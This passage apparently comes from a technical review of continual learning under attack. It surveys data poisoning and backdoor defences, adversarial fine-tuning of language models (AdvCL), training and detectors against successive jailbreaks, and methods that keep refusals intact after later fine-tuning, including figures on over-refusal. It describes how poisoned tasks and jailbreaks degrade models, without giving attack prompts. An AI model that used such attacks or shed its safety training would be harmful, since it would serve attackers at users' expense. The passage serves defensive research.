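Developers can try to find poisoned examples before training on them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists methods that look for outliers by their nearest neighbours, training loss or the way their features cluster. Pawlak and colleagues point out that most such methods assume only a small share of the data is poisoned. An attacker may control a whole task, however. Checking labels by hand would catch the label swap of Kluss and Bunzel, which fills a class with photos of something else, but it doesn't help when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

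Another safeguard is to test the updated network on old tasks before accepting it. Han and colleagues observe that developers using methods like EWC can't do this if they have discarded all the old data. A small test set would be enough to catch a strong attack. With 100 photos from each of nine earlier tasks, average accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100 with EWC, even the weaker *BrainWash* attack lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 5.2 for normal forgetting. But the developer needs to know how much forgetting is normal, and the test would miss a backdoor, because accuracy on unmarked photos doesn't fall.

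Testing on the new task is less useful because the developer usually validates on a held-out part of the supplied data, which is also poisoned if the attacker has poisoned the whole task. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, validation accuracy looked reasonable while accuracy on clean test photos was much lower.

Their own defence needs no old data. The developer saves the weights before each task, trains, and measures how much the network's internal activations have changed. If they changed more than they did on a task known to be clean, the developer restores the saved weights and skips the task. This defence caught 80 percent of the attacks that corrupted every class in a task and 60 percent of those that corrupted half the classes.

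The overall accuracy of these decisions was 92.3 percent for the first kind of attack and 86.2 percent for the second. Accepting every task would have scored 92 percent, since 92 percent of the tasks were clean. The figures imply that if 80 out of 1,000 tasks were poisoned with the first kind of attack, the method would catch 64 of them and raise about 61 false alarms. For the second kind, it would catch 48 and raise about 106. A false alarm could lead the developer to discard a good task, so it would make sense to inspect the flagged data first.

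Replay also helps. Pawlak and colleagues found that their attack was much less effective when the network was given stored photos from earlier tasks, because this made training more like joint training. The defense relies on the stored photos being clean, and they may not be once some come from a poisoned task.

Stronger penalties on weight changes are less promising. In one experiment by Pawlak and colleagues, a stronger penalty reduced the harm to later tasks but increased the relative loss on earlier ones from 3.1 to 7.1 percent. Abbasi and colleagues found that a stronger EWC penalty only slightly weakened their attack and considerably lowered the network's overall performance.

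*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) proposes purification and selective recovery as a defence against an attacker who has poisoned part of every task's data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence called task-to-task verification and proves that learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. An attacker who poisons one task in every ten indefinitely would break that condition.

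## Adversarial training during sequential fine-tuning of language models

PGD can't work directly on text because it needs changes that can be arbitrarily small. An attacker can make a pixel 3 percent brighter, but text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the smallest possible edit replaces one token with another.

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can change by any amount. Adversarial training for language models therefore usually perturbs the embeddings, applying PGD to them much as it would to pixels.

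Developers also seldom retrain all of a language model's weights for a new task. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze each weight matrix $W$ and train a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the rank is 32, they train 64,000 weights instead of a million. Even so, if successive tasks train the same correction, a later task can overwrite the changes made for an earlier one.

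### AdvCL

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvCL, which combines embedding perturbations with LoRA and adds three terms to the ordinary training loss.

The first, Intra-Smooth, is adversarial training on a quarter of each batch. For a text $x$ with embeddings $E(x)$ and correct answer $y$, it looks for the perturbation

$$\Delta^\star = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\Delta),\, y\big)$$

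and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. The default is a single PGD step with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, where the budget limits the total size of the change to all the embeddings in the text.

Proto-Clip keeps a running average $c_t$ of the model's internal representations of the current task's texts. If a text's representation $h(x)$ has a cosine similarity $S$ above 0.8 with that average, the model pays a penalty:

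$$L_{\text{clip}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; S(h(x), c_t) - 0.8\big)\big]^2$$

This is meant to stop the model from specialising too much in the current task.

Inter-Align uses the average representation $c_{t-1}$ from the previous task. Suppose the model has learned to recognise emotions in tweets and is now learning to sort news articles by topic. Inter-Align shifts an article's embeddings by at most 0.03 to bring its representation closer to the average for the tweets. The model is then trained to give the right topic for the shifted article.

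Inter-Align's loss doesn't directly reward the model for bringing neighbouring tasks closer together, and the measured effect is small. The distance between the tasks' average representations shrank by 4.35 percent, and the average distance between individual texts by 0.61 percent. AdvCL stores no old examples or models, so by the sixth task none of its loss terms involves the first four tasks.

### Results under five attacks

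Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, on six tasks in a row: detecting anger, classifying emotions, sorting news, judging whether one sentence follows from another, summarising articles and writing headlines. Each task had 2,000 training items and 200 test items. They scored the first four tasks by accuracy and the last two by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text. All results are averages of three runs.

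The attacks were PGD with five and ten steps, FGSM, random noise, and a word-level attack that replaced some words with synonyms or misspelled them. In the table, performance is the final average over the six tasks, and forgetting is in points:

| Method | Clean performance | Clean forgetting | Performance under attack | Forgetting under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 55.21 | 3.42 | 37.47 | 8.78 |
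| With Intra-Smooth | 55.90 | 2.70 | 43.23 | 4.04 |
| With Proto-Clip | 55.29 | 3.38 | 36.24 | 9.76 |
| With Inter-Align | 55.36 | 2.20 | 39.33 | 5.14 |
| AdvCL (all three) | 56.64 | 1.50 | 44.22 | 2.76 |
| Replay | 55.61 | 1.70 | 40.85 | 3.89 |
| Replay with Intra-Smooth | 57.89 | 1.30 | 45.75 | 2.61 |

Intra-Smooth alone accounts for 5.8 of the 6.8 points that AdvCL gains under attack. Replay with Intra-Smooth did slightly better than AdvCL, although it stored only 40 examples per task.

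AdvCL's gain in robustness comes mostly from keeping it on earlier tasks. This can be seen with the equation used for FLAIR, which splits the final average into the average when tasks are new and the effect of later training. Under attack, plain training averaged 43.7 on tasks it had just learned, and AdvCL averaged 44.6. Later training lowered the plain average by 6.3 points and AdvCL's by only 0.3. FLAIR reduced forgetting partly by making the model less robust on new tasks, but there is no sign of that with AdvCL.

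Even without protection, forgetting was mild compared with that in the image classifiers that lost about 70 points of robust accuracy. The language model starts with broad abilities, and the budget is tiny. The last two tasks also got only 20 training steps each, versus 160 for the others, which left little opportunity for forgetting.

The embedding attacks are also unrealistic. Liu and colleagues found that after one PGD step at the usual budget, the token nearest to each perturbed embedding was always the original token. No typed text could produce such an input. Of the five attacks, an ordinary user could carry out only the word-level one, and the published average combines it with the other four.

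### What 200 test items can show

With 200 items and an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error for one task is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

Averaging over six tasks reduces it to about 1.4 points. Repeating the training with other seeds doesn't help if every run is tested on the same items.

If the errors of two methods were independent, their averages would have to differ by about 4 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95 percent level. Both methods are tested on the same items, so the required difference is probably smaller. It would be about 2.5 points if they disagreed on a fifth of the items. For differences in forgetting, a similar calculation gives about 4 points if a fifth of the answers change between right and wrong during later training.

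Under attack, AdvCL and Intra-Smooth each improve on plain training by margins that pass these tests, for both performance and forgetting. The difference between AdvCL and Intra-Smooth alone (1.0 point of performance and 1.3 of forgetting) does not pass. AdvCL's 1.4-point gain on clean data and the lead of replay with Intra-Smooth over AdvCL also fail. There is good evidence that adversarial training helped, but little evidence that the other two parts added anything.

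AdvCL's clean figures are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report the final average score, the change on earlier tasks, and how each task's score when new compares with that of a model trained on that task alone. These three measures should satisfy a simple identity. They do for every other version in the ablation, but AdvCL's row is off by 1.6 points, which is more than its clean gain.

A second task order supports the main result. Under PGD, performance rose from 32.34 to 42.12 and forgetting fell from 8.47 to 1.15 points. However, Inter-Align alone raised forgetting to 11.07 points, so its benefit in the first order may have been luck.

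### Attack strength and cost

Clean forgetting rose with the number of PGD steps in training, from 2.70 points with one step to 3.56 with three and 3.93 with ten. Clean performance stayed at about 55.9. These differences are well within the margin of error, but they give no reason to use the extra compute that more steps require.

Forgetting on clean data did not rise or fall steadily with the perturbation budget. It was 2.70 points at a budget of 0.10, 6.04 at 0.15, and 1.55 at 0.30. Liu and colleagues suggest that medium-sized perturbations disturb the model without giving it a consistent signal. Random variation is at least as plausible an explanation, since even the largest increase is under 4 points. At 0.30, Intra-Smooth alone matched the full method on clean data, scoring 56.66, but it no longer helped much on tasks the model hadn't yet seen.

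Liu and colleagues estimate that AdvCL adds 37.5 percent to the computation. Intra-Smooth runs one attack step on 25 percent of each batch, Inter-Align runs one on 12.5 percent, and Proto-Clip adds almost no computation. The estimate covers only the search for perturbations. If the perturbed texts are added to the normal batch, training on them would roughly double the overhead. Even then, AdvCL would need far less computation than running ten-step PGD on every example.

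### How refusing differs from classifying

In AdvCL's tasks, a small perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. Much of the recent work on language models instead concerns the refusal of harmful requests, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around that refusal.

An attacker writing a jailbreak can reword the whole request, add a fictional setting or disguise it as something technical, so there is no perturbation budget or other fixed set of permitted changes to train against. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Because there is no label to check answers against, they usually have another model judge whether each answer is harmful.

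A language model that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also have to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model turns down. An image classifier can't get a perfect score this way, because a network that gives every photo the same label gets most of them wrong.

### Training against successive jailbreaks

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used one language model to invent jailbreaks and trained another to refuse them. In each of two rounds, the attacker practised against the current defender, and the defender then trained on the successful attacks paired with refusals, and on ordinary conversations.

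On six known kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 15.0 percent to 0.2 percent after the first round and 0.0 percent after the second. One attack, which hid requests in computer code, accounted for most of the initial rate. Its success rate fell from 68.5 percent to zero after both rounds.

The defences against earlier attacks therefore survived, but the test was easier than it may seem. To limit forgetting, Wang and colleagues restarted each round from the original defender and apparently kept adding successful attacks to a single store, so their method was closer to repeated joint training than to continual learning.

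New attacks were harder to stop. With eight attempts per goal, the trained attacker succeeded on 73 percent of goals against the original defender and 4 percent after the first round of defence. Further training raised the attacker's success rate to 9 percent, and the second round of defence lowered it to 7 percent. That last drop amounts to two of the 100 goals, and the attacker was not trained against the final defender.

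An attack that was not in the training set still succeeded 96 percent of the time after the first round and 38 percent after the second. These rates come from a simple rule for detecting success. The rule counted every attempt against the original defender as a success, but a language model judge rated most of the answers safe.

The defender's average score on 11 tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.20 to 56.32, because gains on some tests, such as one of the two coding tests, offset losses on others. Its score on school mathematics fell from 75.44 to 68.46, and its score on following instructions fell from 60.07 to 54.08.

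*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) comes closer to a true sequence. Its defence adapts while the model is in use, as different kinds of jailbreak arrive one after another, with 500 examples of each. It reports that the defence still worked against the first kind when it returned after another. It detects refusals by looking for standard opening phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is a crude test. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) doesn't change the model's weights. It collects safety rules from past attacks in an external memory, so new training can't overwrite old defences.

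A separate detector turns the problem back into classification, where each prompt is labeled "jailbreak" or "harmless". Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested one in *JailbreaksOverTime* on prompts from ten months of 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. The miss rate rose because the attacks changed, which isn't forgetting, since the detector stayed the same.

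Weekly retraining on all the accumulated prompts, with the detector's own predictions as labels, kept detection at 99.7 percent with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate, compared with 95.8 percent detection for the fixed detector. Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about did no better than leaving it unchanged (97.8 versus 98.0 percent detection, at a 1 percent false alarm rate). This is another poor result for training mainly on examples near the decision boundary. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector.

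### Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

Safety training can also come first, followed by fine-tuning on a harmless task. The experiments below mostly test plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, which is analogous to measuring clean accuracy on an old task. They provide little evidence about whether resistance to jailbreaks survives fine-tuning.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 66.0 percent with plain fine-tuning, 44.8 percent with EWC, 2.7 percent with LwF and 0.5 percent with DER. DER replays stored safety prompts and trains the model to match the safe model's logits on them. It used 250 stored examples and worked nearly as well with 50.

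DER also kept the attack success rate low, at 4.8 percent, when harmful examples made up 30 percent of the new data. LwF failed at 20 percent harmful data, with an attack success rate of 55.6 percent. LwF's reported rates with 10 percent harmful data are identical to those with clean data on all three tasks Alssum and colleagues tried, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, extended this to three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA in all six orders. On average, the attack success rate rose from 5.8 to 33.5 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1 to 68.7 percent for Mistral-7B. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent depending on the order, and was highest when the science questions came last.

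They then replayed 500 safety examples in two ways, by training on the correct responses or by matching the original model's logits. These are averages over three of the orders, in percent. Over-refusal is measured on a set of difficult harmless prompts:

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
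| Plain | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Replay of responses | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching logits | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Plain fine-tuning made Llama refuse fewer prompts of every kind, including harmless ones it had wrongly refused before. Replaying the responses made Mistral very safe, but it also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. Scores on the three tasks were similar throughout, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice either problem.

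Matching logits preserves whatever the original model did, and the original Mistral model answered half the harmful requests. This explains why DER looked so much better in the earlier experiment, where the original model had just had thorough safety training.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured whether each model kept the internal direction associated with refusal. In Mistral, logit matching preserved it almost perfectly (cosine similarity 0.976) and replaying responses preserved it less well (0.718), yet the model trained with replayed responses was far safer. Checking whether a model's internals have been preserved is therefore a poor substitute for testing its behaviour.

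*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) filters the new data by dropping examples that produce unusually large gradients, on the theory that these do the most to reverse safety training. After fine-tuning on three tasks in sequence, the attack success rate on one benchmark was 5.6 times lower than with the baseline.

### Robust policy optimisation

All of these methods require control over the later fine-tuning. A developer who releases a model's weights doesn't have that. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to prepare the model in advance with a method called FRPO. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the objective is

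$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{Q:\; \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\,\le\,\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q$ is any model that later fine-tuning might produce. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' answers differ on average, and $\rho$ is the limit on that difference. This has the same structure as adversarial training, but the adversary changes the model instead of the input.

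Adversarial training needs PGD to search for the worst case. Here the inner problem has an exact solution, which turns the reward part of the objective into

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

A small $\lambda$ gives more weight to the worst answers, while a very large one makes the formula a plain average, as in GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, and another earns 1 on 90 percent of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but with $\lambda$ at 0.2 the formula gives it only 0.45 and gives the first 0.8. Fine-tuning could easily make the second model's rare bad answers common. FRPO needs no search, so it takes no more computation than GRPO.

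Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models for safety with each method, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or GSM8K. Afterwards, the FRPO models still refused harmful requests more often than the other models, though the results are shown mostly as curves. After the GSM8K stage, the Mistral models trained with the two methods scored about the same on mathematics, general knowledge and coding, so FRPO didn't protect safety by preventing learning.

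The clearest results come from a test unrelated to safety. Two models, one trained on mathematics with GRPO and the other with FRPO ($\lambda = 2$), each solved 73.0 percent of a set of 500 problems. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO model solved 42.3 percent, below the 56.6 percent it had solved before the mathematics training, while the FRPO model solved 64.5 percent. Both scored about 62 percent on coding.

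FRPO's objective covers only fine-tuning that stays within the KL limit, and Sabbaghi and colleagues used LoRA for the code stage because full fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's performance at mathematics. All their fine-tuning data were benign, so the results don't show whether FRPO would withstand someone deliberately training the refusals away. They also didn't train against one kind of jailbreak and then another. FRPO preserved more of its safety reward when they mixed a few safety examples, with answers written by the model itself, into the GSM8K data, so it works better with replay than without it.
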